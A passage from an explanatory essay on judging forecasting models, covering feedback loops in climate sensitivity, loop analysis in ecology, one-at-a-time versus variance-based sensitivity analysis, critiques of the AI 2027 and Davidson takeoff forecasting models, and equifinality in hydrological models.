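| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.7 | 20 |

This arithmetic is best known for its application to *climate sensitivity*, the eventual rise in average global temperature if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. In *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, Roe and Baker (2007) tried to explain why decades of research had barely narrowed the range of estimates. Without feedbacks, a doubling would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. But warming also puts more water vapour in the air, changes the clouds and melts reflective ice, which alters how much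 heat the planet keeps. Roe and Baker treat these feedbacks as one loop and, from studies of climate models, take its strength to be typically about 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

If the loop's strength is 0.65, the warming is 3.4°C. If the strength is one standard deviation lower, the warming is 2.5°C, and if it is one standard deviation higher, 5.5°C. The uncertainty in the loop's strength is symmetric, but the resulting uncertainty in warming extends much further upwards than downwards. *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?* (Roe and Armour, 2011) gives a 5 per cent chance of less than 2.1°C and a 5 per cent chance of more than 8.6°C on these numbers.

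The climate example also shows why a reviewer should not judge omissions one at a time. In one set of climate models that Roe and Baker cite, the average loop strengths are 0.42 for water vapour (combined with a related change in how temperature falls with height), 0.17 for clouds and 0.11 for the reflectivity of ice and snow. The reflectivity loop would raise the warming only from 1.2°C to 1.35°C if it acted alone, but it raises it from 2.9°C to 4.0°C when the other two are present. In general, if the loops in the model add up to L₁ and the missing loop has strength L₂, the error as a fraction of the true response is L₂/(1 − L₁), which is 27 per cent here.

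Roe and Baker also concluded, more controversially, that better knowledge of the feedbacks would do little to narrow the range of possible warming. Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable*, accepted that the loop amplifies doubt but rejected this conclusion. Roe and Baker had measured doubt about the feedbacks by its standard deviation, but doubt about warming by the probability that it falls between 4.5°C and 8°C. That probability stays between 18 and 20 per cent as the standard deviation goes from 0.10 to 0.20. Hannart and colleagues pointed out that the probability of falling in a fixed interval is a poor measure of a distribution's width. By a standard measure, doubt about warming shrinks roughly in proportion to doubt about the feedbacks. Halving the standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.065 narrows the middle half of the warming distribution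 from about 1.8°C to 0.9°C.

Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, criticized the formula that divides by 1 − L because it assumes that each further degree of warming feeds back as strongly as the last. This is a good approximation for small changes, but as L approaches one the formula gives changes too large for the approximation to hold. They kept the next term in the equation. If ΔR is the extra heating and a measures how much the feedback weakens with warming, then at L = 1 the warming is √(ΔR/a), which is finite. They argued that a small disturbance causes a very large response only near a tipping point, where one steady climate disappears and the planet moves to another.

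The mathematical point is correct, but how much it matters depends on the size of a. Roe and Armour estimated from many published studies that a is at most 0.06. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, so the warming at L = 1 would be at least 7.9°C. The extra term removes the infinity but still allows a great deal of warming. It also makes the distribution less lopsided, but not symmetric. In the simple formula, the distance from the median to the upper 5 per cent point is 4 times the distance to the lower one. With a = 0.06 it is 2.8 times, and a would have to be 20 times larger to make the two distances equal. In their reply, *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity" by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*, Roe and Baker (2011) maintained that nonlinearity could matter only for exotic and improbable events.

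The amplification of doubt therefore holds up against both objections, but the claim that research cannot reduce the doubt does not. Roe and Baker correctly expected little change in the range in the next report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The likely range was 2 to 4.5°C in 2007 and 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2013. But the 2021 report narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C by combining several lines of evidence, an approach that Roe and Armour had considered among the most promising.

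If a forecaster leaves out a positive feedback loop, the central estimate will be too low and the range will be much too narrow, especially at the top. Adding the loop back with a single best guess for its strength corrects the central estimate but leaves the range too narrow.

### Paths that reverse the answer

In the examples so far, the missing part changed the size of the response but not its direction. If y would settle down on its own, a push that acts only on x cannot move x in the opposite direction to the push. The direction becomes uncertain when a change affects the forecast quantity through more than one route.

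Suppose a fishing fleet wants to know whether culling seals would leave more cod. Seals eat cod, and with everything else fixed, 1 per cent fewer seals means 0.3 per cent more cod. But seals also eat another fish that preys on young cod. If 1 per cent fewer seals means 0.4 per cent more of this predator, and each extra per cent of the predator means 0.5 per cent fewer cod, the indirect effect reduces cod by 0.2 per cent, and cod still increase overall. If the predator instead increases by 0.8 per cent, the indirect effect reduces cod by 0.4 per cent, and cod decline. Any effect of cod on this predator would make the net change smaller but would not change its sign. A model that omits the predator forecasts more cod whatever parameter values it uses.

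The ecologist Richard Levins developed *loop analysis* for such problems. It needs only the direction of each link. Justus (2005), in *Qualitative Scientific Modeling and Loop Analysis*, uses Levins's own classification of models to describe it as a method that gives up precision for generality and realism. The analyst draws an arrow for every direct effect and marks it plus or minus. To find how a lasting push on one variable affects another, the analyst traces every path between them that visits no variable twice, multiplies the signs along each path, and checks the variables off the path. If those variables would settle down by themselves, the path keeps its sign. If nothing restores them, the path contributes nothing. If the system is stable and all the contributing paths have the same sign, the direction of the response is certain.

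Loop analysis gives the right answer for the original valley without any numbers. Extra food acts directly on the prey, but the predators are not on that path and have no self-limiting link, so the path contributes nothing and prey numbers stay the same. The path from food through prey to predators is positive, so predators increase. In the seal example, the two paths to cod have opposite signs, and the method cannot determine which effect is stronger. According to the documentation for *Loop Analyst*, a program that performs these calculations, all the variables must also turn over at speeds within about a factor of ten of one another.

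Conflicts between paths become more common as models grow. If every variable affects every other, 16 paths connect any two variables in a five-variable model, and 109,601 in a ten-variable model. Real systems have far fewer links, but often enough for some paths to conflict. The analyst then needs numerical values for the slopes, and computes the responses by arranging the slopes in a matrix and inverting it. As *Local sign stability and its implications for spectra of sparse random graphs* (2023) explains for models of ecosystems, the responses can become very large when this matrix is close to having no inverse. This is the many-variable equivalent of L approaching one.

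In 1988 the ecologist Peter Yodzis examined how accurately ecologists must measure the interactions between species to predict the effects of *press perturbations*. In a press perturbation, someone keeps adding or removing members of one species until the other species reach new levels. Yodzis supposed that ecologists knew the size of each direct interaction to within a factor of ten, which would be respectable for field data, and worked out the long-term responses in whole food webs. Often he could not determine whether a species would increase or decrease, or which interactions would have the largest effects. He also warned that short-term observations are a poor guide to long-term effects, as the temporary rise in prey in the valley illustrates.

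Such forecasts can still be useful despite his result. *How to predict community responses to perturbations* (2013) applies the matrix method to the food web of Gatun Lake in Panama. Some predictions had the wrong sign, including a predicted increase in one top predator. This was probably because a few numbers were wrong, such as how sharply competing predators would react to the loss of a shared prey. But the paper concludes that food webs often follow the basic logic of direct and indirect effects, even though the details are sensitive to wrong numbers. So a reviewer has reason to doubt a forecast of direction only when a strong omitted path opposes the paths in the model and plausible numbers could make either effect larger.

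### What fitting does to the links that remain

When modellers estimate links from data, the estimates absorb some of the effects of what the model leaves out. Taylor describes a 1969 experiment by John Vandermeer with four competing species of single-celled animals, each of which should have reduced the growth of the others. Vandermeer's fitted model matched the data fairly well and correctly predicted which species could coexist. But in three of the six pairs, one species appeared to benefit from the other, as a predator benefits from its prey. The animals fed on live bacteria that grew in the tubes and had no equation in the model. Taylor suggests that the animals may have affected one another only through this shared food.

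To see what such a fit can hide, Taylor invented a community of three plants and five animals in which he knew every link. He then used only the data that ecologists would have if they tracked just the animals, and found the links that best reproduced the animals' numbers over time. The match was very close, but in the fitted model, animals lower in the food web appeared to prey on the top consumer.

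Taylor next used loop analysis to predict whether each animal would increase or decrease after a lasting change to each of the five. The strange fitted links gave the right direction in 22 of 25 cases, but poor estimates of the size of the change. The true links among the animals, without the plants, were useless because they gave the wrong answer about whether the community was stable. One invented community cannot show how common this is, and Taylor calls for further investigation. He also found that the fitted links change with the starting populations, so a model that does well in one set of conditions may fail in another. Still, a reviewer who finds an implausible link in a fitted model should be careful about correcting only that link. It may account for the effects of something the model leaves out, and correcting it without adding the missing part could make the forecasts worse.

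## Reading a sensitivity analysis

Most published forecasts come with a *sensitivity analysis*, a study of how a model's output changes when its inputs or assumptions change. How much the output changes can depend on a choice somebody made when writing the equations. An input that barely affects the forecast may therefore still matter in the real world, though readers tend to conclude that errors in it don't matter.

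### Moving one input, or all of them

In a *one-at-a-time* analysis, the modeller sets every input to its best guess, then moves each one up and down in turn while holding the others fixed. Saltelli and Annoni, in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), call this the most popular kind of sensitivity analysis. The results are easy to read because any change in the output must come from the input that moved. But they describe the model only around one combination of inputs, and an input's effect often depends on the values of the others.

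Suppose a company's gain from currency trading is y = x₁x₂, where x₁ is the amount of foreign currency it holds (negative if it owes the currency) and x₂ is the change in the exchange rate. Both are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely and zero as the best guess. A one-at-a-time analysis varies each input while holding the other at its best guess. Since the gain is zero whenever either input is zero, the analysis shows no effect from either, even though the gain can be anything from −1 to 1. If the best guess for x₂ had been 0.5, the same analysis would have shown that x₁ matters a good deal.

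A *variance-based* analysis draws all the inputs at random together, then divides the variance of the output among them. Its usual measures are the Sobol indices. The *first-order index* of an input xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var[E(y | xᵢ)] / Var(y)

where E(y | xᵢ) is the average output, over all the other inputs, when xᵢ has a given value. If the inputs are independent of one another, Sᵢ is the share of the variance that one would expect to remove by learning xᵢ. The *total index* Tᵢ adds every interaction that involves xᵢ. With three inputs, as *Demonstration of the Relationship between Sensitivity and Identifiability for Inverse Uncertainty Quantification* (2018) spells out, T₁ = S₁ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₁₂₃. For independent inputs, Tᵢ is also the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if one knew everything except xᵢ.

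In the currency example, each input has a variance of 1/3 and the gain has a variance of 1/9. For any fixed x₁, the gain averages zero over the possible values of x₂, so S₁ is zero, and S₂ is zero for the same reason. If x₂ is known but x₁ is not, the remaining variance is x₂²/3, which averages 1/9, the full variance of the gain. T₁ is therefore one, and the same reasoning gives one for T₂. They add up to two because both count the same interaction.

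First-order indices alone would therefore also have missed the effect. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) treats an input as non-influential only if its total index is close to zero. A reader who has only first-order indices can add them up. If the inputs are independent, any amount by which the sum falls short of one comes from interactions.

Feedback loops make interactions common. If two loops each have a strength of 0.4, the response is 1/(1 − 0.8), or five times the direct effect. If each strength could be wrong by 0.05 in either direction, varying one at a time gives responses between 4 and 6.7 times the direct effect, but varying both together gives 3.3 to 10 times.

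### How often published analyses fall short

In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (2019), Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and concluded that 42 per cent failed to explore the possible combinations of inputs properly. Of all 280, 34 per cent varied one input at a time and 41 per cent used a *global* method, which varies the inputs together. The other 25 per cent had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis.

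Changing one input at a time is adequate when the model is linear, because each input then has the same effect whatever the values of the others. Only 7 per cent of the papers clearly used such a model, and for about a third the reviewers could not tell. Even if every unclear model was linear, over 20 per cent of the papers used inadequate methods, and the reviewers' upper bound is 65 per cent. Saltelli and colleagues suspect that less prominent papers do worse. They also searched the text of a much larger set of papers for known global methods and found that an even smaller share used one, although such a search misses papers that use simpler global methods without naming them.

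A one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis tests few of the possible combinations of inputs. With three inputs, the possible combinations form a cube, and every point tested lies inside the largest ball that fits in it. That ball takes up about half the cube's volume. With ten inputs, the equivalent ball takes up 0.25 per cent of the volume, and the analysis tests points along only a few lines inside it.

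Part of the explanation is that researchers lack training in statistics and copy the methods of well-known papers. Saltelli and colleagues also mention a less innocent reason, which is that an honest global analysis may produce a wider range than its owners would like to see. For example, a cost-benefit study may show that a project could bring either a large gain or a large loss.

Even a flawless global sensitivity analysis measures only how sensitive the equation is to a parameter. Nature may be sensitive to something else, as the geologist Orrin Pilkey and Linda Pilkey-Jarvis point out. Two models of AI progress show how much the two sensitivities can differ.

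### A forecast that ignores its starting point

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. A supplement by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic used a model to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI that can do the coding in AI research much faster and more cheaply than people can. The group has since built a successor to the model, but the original is still a clear example of insensitivity caused by a model's equations.

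The simpler of the supplement's two methods starts from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent success, a figure from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Each forecaster chose a horizon that would amount to superhuman coding. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, and Lifland chose ten years. The model then computes how long the horizon takes to grow from 15 minutes to the chosen length. In 40 to 45 per cent of runs, growth is *superexponential*, faster than any steady doubling. About as many runs use ordinary exponential growth, and the rest use slower growth. The method then adds a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast, and shortens the total to allow for AI R&D automation.

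In the superexponential runs, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes T₀, then n doublings take

T₀(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T₀(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 10T₀. Infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first.

To see what this does to the forecast, take a first doubling of 4 months and a target of 167 hours, which is about a month of work, and leave out AI R&D automation for now:

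| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Months, superexponential | Months, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9.4 | 25 | 38 |
| 15 seconds | 15.3 | 32 | 61 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 45.2 | 39.7 | 181 |

Making the starting horizon 60 times shorter delays the exponential forecast by about two years and the superexponential one by 7 months. Shortening it by a further factor of a billion, from seconds to nanoseconds, delays the superexponential forecast by less than 8 more months. A system with a 15-nanosecond horizon can do nothing, yet the superexponential curve predicts that it will be able to do a month's work in less than three and a half years.

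The target has just as little effect on the forecast. One forecaster thought a superhuman coder required ten years of work and the other a month and a half, an 80-fold difference. This shifts the forecast by about 25 months on the exponential curve and about 7 months on the superexponential curve.

The superexponential runs use a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date, so in a one-at-a-time analysis the forecast would appear robust to errors in measuring today's AI and to disagreement about the goal. That robustness comes from the choice of curve, not from evidence about AI.

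### What the critics found and what Lifland conceded

Peter Johnson found the problem by running the model's code with different starting horizons. He reported that the forecast hardly depended on what AI can currently do. Lifland replied that the median dates on Johnson's graph did vary, from 2027 to 2035, although the most likely date stayed around 2027 or 2028. Johnson then looked at only the superexponential runs and found that the dates barely changed between a starting horizon of 15 milliseconds and one of 4 hours, a nearly millionfold difference.

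*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous physicist titotal, reports a test in which a Reddit user cut the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035. With such a low start, the superexponential runs still finish almost on schedule, while the others finish many years later. The median falls among the later runs because the superexponential runs make up slightly less than half of the total. If they had made up 55 per cent, the median would also have stayed early, and the model would have looked insensitive by both measures. A reader should therefore ask for the whole distribution, since the mode or the median alone can hide or exaggerate how much the forecast responds to a changed input.

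Johnson also pointed out that the model's trends do not respond to limits on resources, such as the chips needed for experiments. As a result, the model implies wildly implausible values for quantities it does not report, such as the effective compute AI companies would need. Nordhaus applied the same check of implied quantities to *Beyond the Limits*.

The insensitivity would be a smaller problem if there were good evidence for the curve, and much of titotal's critique concerns that evidence. The curve reaches infinity after a time equal to T₀, the length of the first doubling, divided by the fraction by which each doubling shortens. The original model set that fraction to exactly 10 per cent in every run, although its value matters a fair amount. Starting from 15 minutes, with a 4-month first doubling, the curve reaches the 167-hour target in 31 months if the fraction is 5 per cent and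 in 21 months if it is 15 per cent.

One argument for the curve was that AI companies now release models sooner after training than they used to. But that would make measured progress look faster than it was, which is evidence against the curve, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Another was that METR had found a doubling time of about three and a half months for 2024 and 2025, compared with seven months over the longer period. That rests on few data points, and it could equally mean that growth has moved to a faster but steady rate. The best remaining argument is that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less additional skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. This may be true, but it doesn't support 10 per cent in particular, or a curve that reaches infinity. titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three parameters, to METR's data. They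 fit about equally well, but one gives an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

The allowance for AI R&D automation adds further acceleration, even in the runs labelled exponential. It multiplies the pace of algorithmic research by a factor that starts at about 1.1 and grows as AI improves. When titotal ran the same equation backwards, it gave a factor of about 0.6 for 2022, which implies that research had sped up by well over 50 per cent in a few years. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped it up by 3 to 30 per cent.

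The supplement's second and preferred method included a sensitivity test that could not fail. To predict when AI would score 1.5, their estimate for the best human, on a set of machine-learning engineering tasks called RE-Bench, the forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores. They assumed that the curve would level off at 2.0 and reported that ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 gave much the same answer. All of those ceilings are above 1.5, and as titotal notes, a ceiling of 1.4 would mean that AI never reaches 1.5. Lifland replies that a low ceiling makes no sense, because reference solutions already score 1.0 and people have good reason to think much higher scores are possible. That is a fair argument for a high ceiling, but the test added no support for it. The simulation also did not use the fitted date, but dates that the forecasters had estimated themselves. Lifland said that the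 fit had informed those estimates and agreed to make this clearer.

Lifland also conceded the main point about the starting horizon. He said that the behaviour at very low horizons was probably wrong, and that he would have given aggressive superexponential growth a much lower probability if AI's starting horizon had been lower. In effect, he had chosen that probability with today's horizon in mind. This is a valid defence against the nanosecond test, which changes the horizon but leaves the probability at 45 per cent, but it doesn't help much with smaller changes. Measurements of AI's horizon could easily be wrong by a factor of two or four, and errors of that size barely change the results of the superexponential runs.

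Lifland argued that every forecast of advanced AI has to rely on intuitive estimates, and that publishing a flawed model is better than giving dates without any reasoning. He and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, though Lifland later said the corrections might move their median significantly. Publishing the code made the criticism possible, but Johnson complained that the assumption that dominated the early dates appeared only in a table. Lifland replied that an expandable note in the *AI 2027* story also mentioned it, but agreed that it deserved more prominence.

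### When harder tasks bring automation forward

The second model's output responds strongly to an input, but in a direction few people would expect. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the model for a 2023 report on *takeoff speed*, the time between AI that can do 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive work and AI that can do all of it. With his best guesses as inputs, the model gave a takeoff of about three and a half years, ending by about 2040.

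The model measures how hard a task is to automate by the effective compute needed to train an AI to do it, counted in FLOP (arithmetic operations). Spending on researchers and hardware raises the effective compute available. When a training run becomes large enough for some share of tasks, AI takes over those tasks and people move to the rest. At 6 per cent automation, investors "wake up" to the technology's potential and spend much more. AI also automates more of AI R&D, which speeds up the rest of the process.

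Two inputs describe how difficult the tasks are to automate. F is the compute required for full automation, which Davidson put at 10³⁶ FLOP. The gap, G, is F divided by the compute required for 20 per cent automation. Davidson's best guess for G was 10⁴, so 20 per cent automation needs 10³² FLOP.

Suppose someone thinks the hardest tasks are a thousand times harder than Davidson thought, but keeps his estimate for the first 20 per cent. They raise F to 10³⁹ and G to 10⁷, which leaves the 20 per cent requirement at 10³². A critic of the model tried this and found that 6 per cent automation, and with it the surge in investment, arrived about two and a half years earlier.

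The reason is in how the code fills in the rest of the curve. It takes u, the seventh root of G, and divides F by u a set number of times for each level of automation:

| Share of tasks automated | Divisions by u | FLOP needed (power of ten), F = 10³⁶, G = 10⁴ | FLOP needed (power of ten), F = 10³⁹, G = 10⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 36 | 39 |
| 50% | 4 | 33.7 | 35 |
| 20% | 7 | 32 | 32 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 31.1 | 30.5 |
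| 5% | 9.5 | 30.6 | 29.5 |

Dividing by u seven times is the same as dividing by G once, so the 20 per cent row doesn't change when G does. The 5 per cent requirement is the 20 per cent requirement divided by u another two and a half times. When G grows a thousandfold, u grows by a factor of 2.7, and the 5 per cent requirement falls by a factor of about 12. The code interpolates between the rows, so the 6 per cent requirement falls by a factor of almost 10. Changing G stretches the whole curve around its fixed point at 20 per cent, so raising one end lowers the other.

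The critic rewrote the code so that the requirements below 20 per cent were fixed fractions of the 20 per cent requirement. At Davidson's best guesses, the fractions match his, and the two versions give nearly the same forecast. But when the hardest tasks become harder, the date of 6 per cent automation doesn't change in the new version, and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of 8.6.

The opposite change gives an equally odd result. Suppose an algorithmic trick will turn 20 per cent automation into full automation almost at once, so that G is close to one. In Davidson's version, the investment surge then arrives 3 years later than before, because the early tasks have become about as hard to automate as those at the 20 per cent level. Full automation arrives a little over one year earlier. In the rewritten version, the date of the surge doesn't change, and full automation arrives 3.4 years earlier.

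Davidson suggested in reply that if tasks turn out to be bunched above 20 per cent, one should expect them to be more bunched below it too. By the same reasoning, a larger gap at the top is evidence of a larger gap at the bottom, and the model's response is reasonable. That could be right for someone who learns about tasks in general, but it is less convincing for someone who learns only that a few kinds of work, such as those that need a different and more expensive form of training, are harder than expected. The code handles both cases the same way. Davidson also wrote that he expected the gap between about 1 and 20 per cent to be at least roughly as large as the one between 20 and 100 per cent, but his default curve makes it much smaller. Adjusting the rewritten version to match his stated view brings its dates forward by a little over two years.

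### From the model to the world

Davidson drew the broader lesson from his model that, for a given F, a slower takeoff goes with an earlier arrival of full automation. With F fixed, a larger gap means the early tasks are easier, so automation starts sooner and has longer to attract investment and speed up research. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer's comments on his report, asks him to flag this counter-intuitive result wherever it comes up.

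The critic accepts this as a fact about the model but not about AI. The result depends on changing G while leaving every other input alone. In the world, whatever makes takeoff slow might change other things as well. Suppose takeoff is slow because companies run into bottlenecks when they use AI for harder tasks. The same bottlenecks may make it harder for AI to substitute for human researchers, which the model treats as a separate input. They may also make very expensive models uneconomic to run, which removes another route to early automation. When the critic changed these inputs along with G and kept F at its original value, a slower takeoff came with *later* full automation.

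The critic concludes that a modeller needs *bridging premises* to get from a model's results to claims about the world. These are statements of what each variable stands for, supported by arguments that the real things interact as they do in the equations. One such premise here would be that, given F, the causes of slow takeoff are roughly independent of the causes of late automation. Davidson's report discusses the input values at length but, according to the critic, does not defend that premise.

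Davidson commented on a draft of the criticism, and the critic expected him still to disagree with parts of it. Davidson said that many readers have never thought through particular futures in such detail, so they have no firm prior view that the model could contradict. The critic thinks this makes matters worse, because such readers will absorb the model's assumptions without noticing them. Both points seem right. A model can help people start thinking about an unfamiliar subject, but because the subject is new to them, they may be the least able to spot what the model leaves out.

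Bridging premises are most needed when a modeller stretches an input to cover a missing component. Davidson noted that his model omits new kinds of work that automation may create and that AI cannot yet do. He suggested allowing for them by raising F to include them and by giving less weight to the tasks that AI has taken over. But the number of new tasks will depend on how long automation takes, which is what the model forecasts. An exogenous input such as F can't represent this dependence unless the user works out the answer beforehand.

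The critic also objects to listing the directions in which omissions bias a model before showing that its structure is roughly right. If you forecast how many meals people will eat next week by multiplying the number of their children by a random number, it would be silly to add that the forecast is too low if people turn out to be hungry. The objection is too strict as a general rule, because it's obvious which way induced traffic pushes the forecast in the road model. But in Davidson's model, making the last tasks harder makes the first ones easier, so you can't trust a guess about direction without running the code.

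### Finding out why the output moves

The easiest check is to enter an absurd value, as in the extreme-condition test. Entering 15 nanoseconds exposed the curve in the AI 2027 model, when a modest range around 15 minutes might not have. Davidson's model fails a similar test. If the 20 per cent requirement stays at 10³² FLOP and F rises to 10⁵⁰, so that the last tasks are practically impossible, the 5 per cent requirement becomes 2.7 million times lower than the 20 per cent one, compared with 27 times lower at his best guesses. Someone who came to believe that some jobs can never be automated would have no reason to conclude that others are a hundred thousand times easier to automate than they had thought.

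An absurd input value can also mislead, because the modeller may not have meant the equations to hold there. It helps to move the input gradually back to a normal value and see whether the odd behaviour fades. In the AI 2027 model it doesn't fade entirely, since the gap between 25 and 32 months is already far too small for a sixtyfold change in what AI can do.

Another check is to remove one structure from the model at a time, such as a feedback or a type of growth. When titotal removed AI R&D automation from the second AI 2027 method, using Lifland's settings, the most likely date did not change but the median became four years later. Lifland ran similar tests on an updated version in May 2025. He reported that removing superexponential growth made superhuman coders by the end of 2027 much less likely, though the probability stayed above 10 per cent. Such tests are more informative than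 any range around the starting horizon because they show how much the forecast depends on an assumption readers may reject.

A switch, such as the choice of curve, can go into a variance-based analysis like any other input. Suppose that the two starting horizons in the first two rows of the horizon table are equally likely, and so are the two curves. The choice of curve then accounts for 59 per cent of the variance in the date, the starting horizon for 32 per cent, and their interaction for the rest. In an analysis that used only the superexponential curve, the variance would be much smaller and the starting horizon would account for all of it. These shares depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Someone who thinks a sixtyfold error in the horizon is impossible would use a narrower range for it, and the choice of curve would then account for a larger share of the variance.

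Testing some structural assumptions requires replacing them instead of removing them. Davidson multiplies hardware by the efficiency of software. His reviewer argues that better software may help more as hardware grows, and cites a comparison of two types of neural network in which the newer type's advantage increased with scale. Extending that pattern from about 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP would make the newer type about 150 times more efficient than a constant multiplier implies. One comparison cannot support an extrapolation across twelve orders of magnitude, but varying the inputs of the original formula would not have revealed this possible interaction.

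If inputs are correlated in reality, the analysis should include that correlation. Suppose a forecast is the difference between two growth rates, each with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the rates are independent, the standard deviation of their difference is 1.4 points. If their correlation is 0.9, it falls to 0.45, while the standard deviation of their sum rises to almost 2. The usual interpretation of the Sobol indices assumes independent inputs, and *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) covers separate methods for dependent ones. Davidson's reviewer asked for simpler measures: the effect of each input averaged over the possible values of the others, the same for pairs of inputs, and the correlation of each input with the result across all the random runs.

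Correlations between things that have never happened are hard to estimate, so it is often easier to add their common cause as a separate input. In Davidson's model, that input could be the severity of bottlenecks, which would then determine both the gap and how easily researchers can be replaced. Lifland's May 2025 update did something similar by making the chance that growth has turned superexponential depend on the horizon that AI has reached. If acceleration began only at a 15-minute horizon, a system that started at 15 seconds would first need about 24 months of ordinary doublings, so the starting point would matter again. The update at least moved the dispute from a side effect of the code to AI itself. Its critic titotal saw no evidence for growth that is steady up to some horizon and accelerates afterwards, and Lifland answers that the case for acceleration is stronger for longer tasks.

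The modeller should also write down the mechanism behind every important sensitivity result. For example, "More lanes shorten journeys because the same traffic spreads out" would prompt a reader to ask whether traffic stays the same. For Davidson's model, the mechanism would be "Harder final tasks bring early automation forward because one parameter sets the spacing of all tasks". A reader could then ask whether anything in the economy links the early tasks to the final ones. For the AI 2027 model, it would be "Today's horizon hardly matters because the curve becomes infinite on a date that doesn't depend on it". If the supplement had included that sentence, readers would have known to ask for evidence about the curve.

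## Checking the model against the past

Forecasters often defend a disputed equation by showing that their model reproduces the past. A good match is evidence against rival models that could not have produced the data. It is much weaker evidence that nothing important is missing, because fitted values can compensate for an omitted part, as they did in Taylor's invented community.

### How a fitted number absorbs a missing part

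Suppose a water company forecasts summer demand from temperature alone. People use 2 litres more a day for washing and drinking with each extra degree, and 6 litres more for watering their gardens. The company has no data on gardens, so it fits a line to past temperatures and total demand, and finds a slope of 8 litres per degree. The line works well in both cool and hot summers.

In general, suppose demand is y = bx + cz, where x is temperature and z is gardening, and gardening depends on temperature as z = dx. A line fitted to x and y alone then has a slope of b + cd. It forecasts correctly as long as gardeners respond to heat as they did before. But if the council bans hosepipes, d falls to zero. A heatwave 5 degrees above normal then adds 10 litres a person, while the line predicts 40.

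Modellers often hold back some of their data, fit the model to the rest and test how well it predicts the data they held back. This catches a model that has matched random noise. It would not have caught the company's mistake if every summer in the records came before the ban, because the gardens affected the held-back summers in the same way as the others. The model of prey without predators had the same weakness, since it fitted every count perfectly but predicted the wrong response to extra food.

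### Many models, one river

Hydrologists have argued for decades about models that fit the same records but give different forecasts. Suppose 1,000 millimetres of rain falls on a river's catchment in a year, and 400 millimetres leaves by the river. In one model the other 600 evaporates, while in another 450 evaporates and 150 seeps into deep rock. Both models match the river gauge exactly. But if felling the catchment's forest would cut evaporation by a third, the first model predicts 200 millimetres more water in the river and the second predicts 150.

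In *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, the hydrologist Keith Beven (2005) uses the word *equifinality* for cases where many models or parameter values fit the available data acceptably and nobody can easily reject them. The word has a long history in the study of landforms, where quite different processes can produce similar hills or valleys. In one of Beven's examples, researchers drew random values for 12 parameters in a model of soil acidity and water quality, and found many combinations that fitted well. The best model is often only slightly better than the rest, and a different one may fit best when the modeller uses different data.

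The main cause is that the measurements contain too little information to determine so many parameters. Adding a missing process can make this worse, because it adds parameters, often without adding measurements. An add-back test can therefore show that an omission matters even when the same data are not enough to estimate its size. Even a perfect model would have this problem if the records of rain and river flow contained errors.

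Beven's remedy is to keep every parameter set that fits acceptably and to forecast with all of them. Critics object that the modeller decides what counts as acceptable, so the resulting range of forecasts has no exact meaning as a probability. Beven replies that the formal statistical alternatives usually assume that the model's structure is correct and treat every mismatch as measurement error, although errors in the structure and the inputs are often much larger. His reply is persuasive for models with known omissions. But keeping many parameter sets does not help when every version of the model leaves out the same process. If every version of the catchment model lacked seepage, for example, they would all forecast 200 millimetres.

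Equifinality also matters less for some questions than for others. Beven notes that a river's response to rain can be simple and easy to identify even when models explain it differently. Any of those models might forecast the effects of an ordinary storm well enough, and their forecasts would differ only for something new, such as cutting down the forest.

James Kirchner drew a stricter conclusion in *Getting the right answers for the right reasons* (2006). He compared models with many parameters to marionettes, because they can be made to match the data even if their premises are unrealistic. He wanted hydrologists to build models with few parameters, so that the models could fail, and to test them more rigorously.

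One such test uses the age of the water. If 400 millimetres flows out each year, water spends an average of one year in a catchment that stores 400 millimetres and five years in one that stores 2,000. Two models could differ this much in storage and still produce the same flow. *A process-based rejectionist framework for evaluating catchment runoff model structure* (Vaché and McDonnell, 2006) included estimates of water age in its tests of runoff models, and this reduced the uncertainty about their parameters.

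### How different climate models matched the same century

The warming in a climate model depends on its climate sensitivity and on its *forcing*, the net extra heating from greenhouse gases and other influences. Among those influences are aerosols, fine particles that mostly come from pollution and on balance cool the planet. In a simple energy balance,

T = (S/3.7)(F − Q)

where T is the warming so far, S is the sensitivity, F is the forcing and Q is the heat flowing into the ocean. The number 3.7 is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, and all the heat flows are in watts per square metre.

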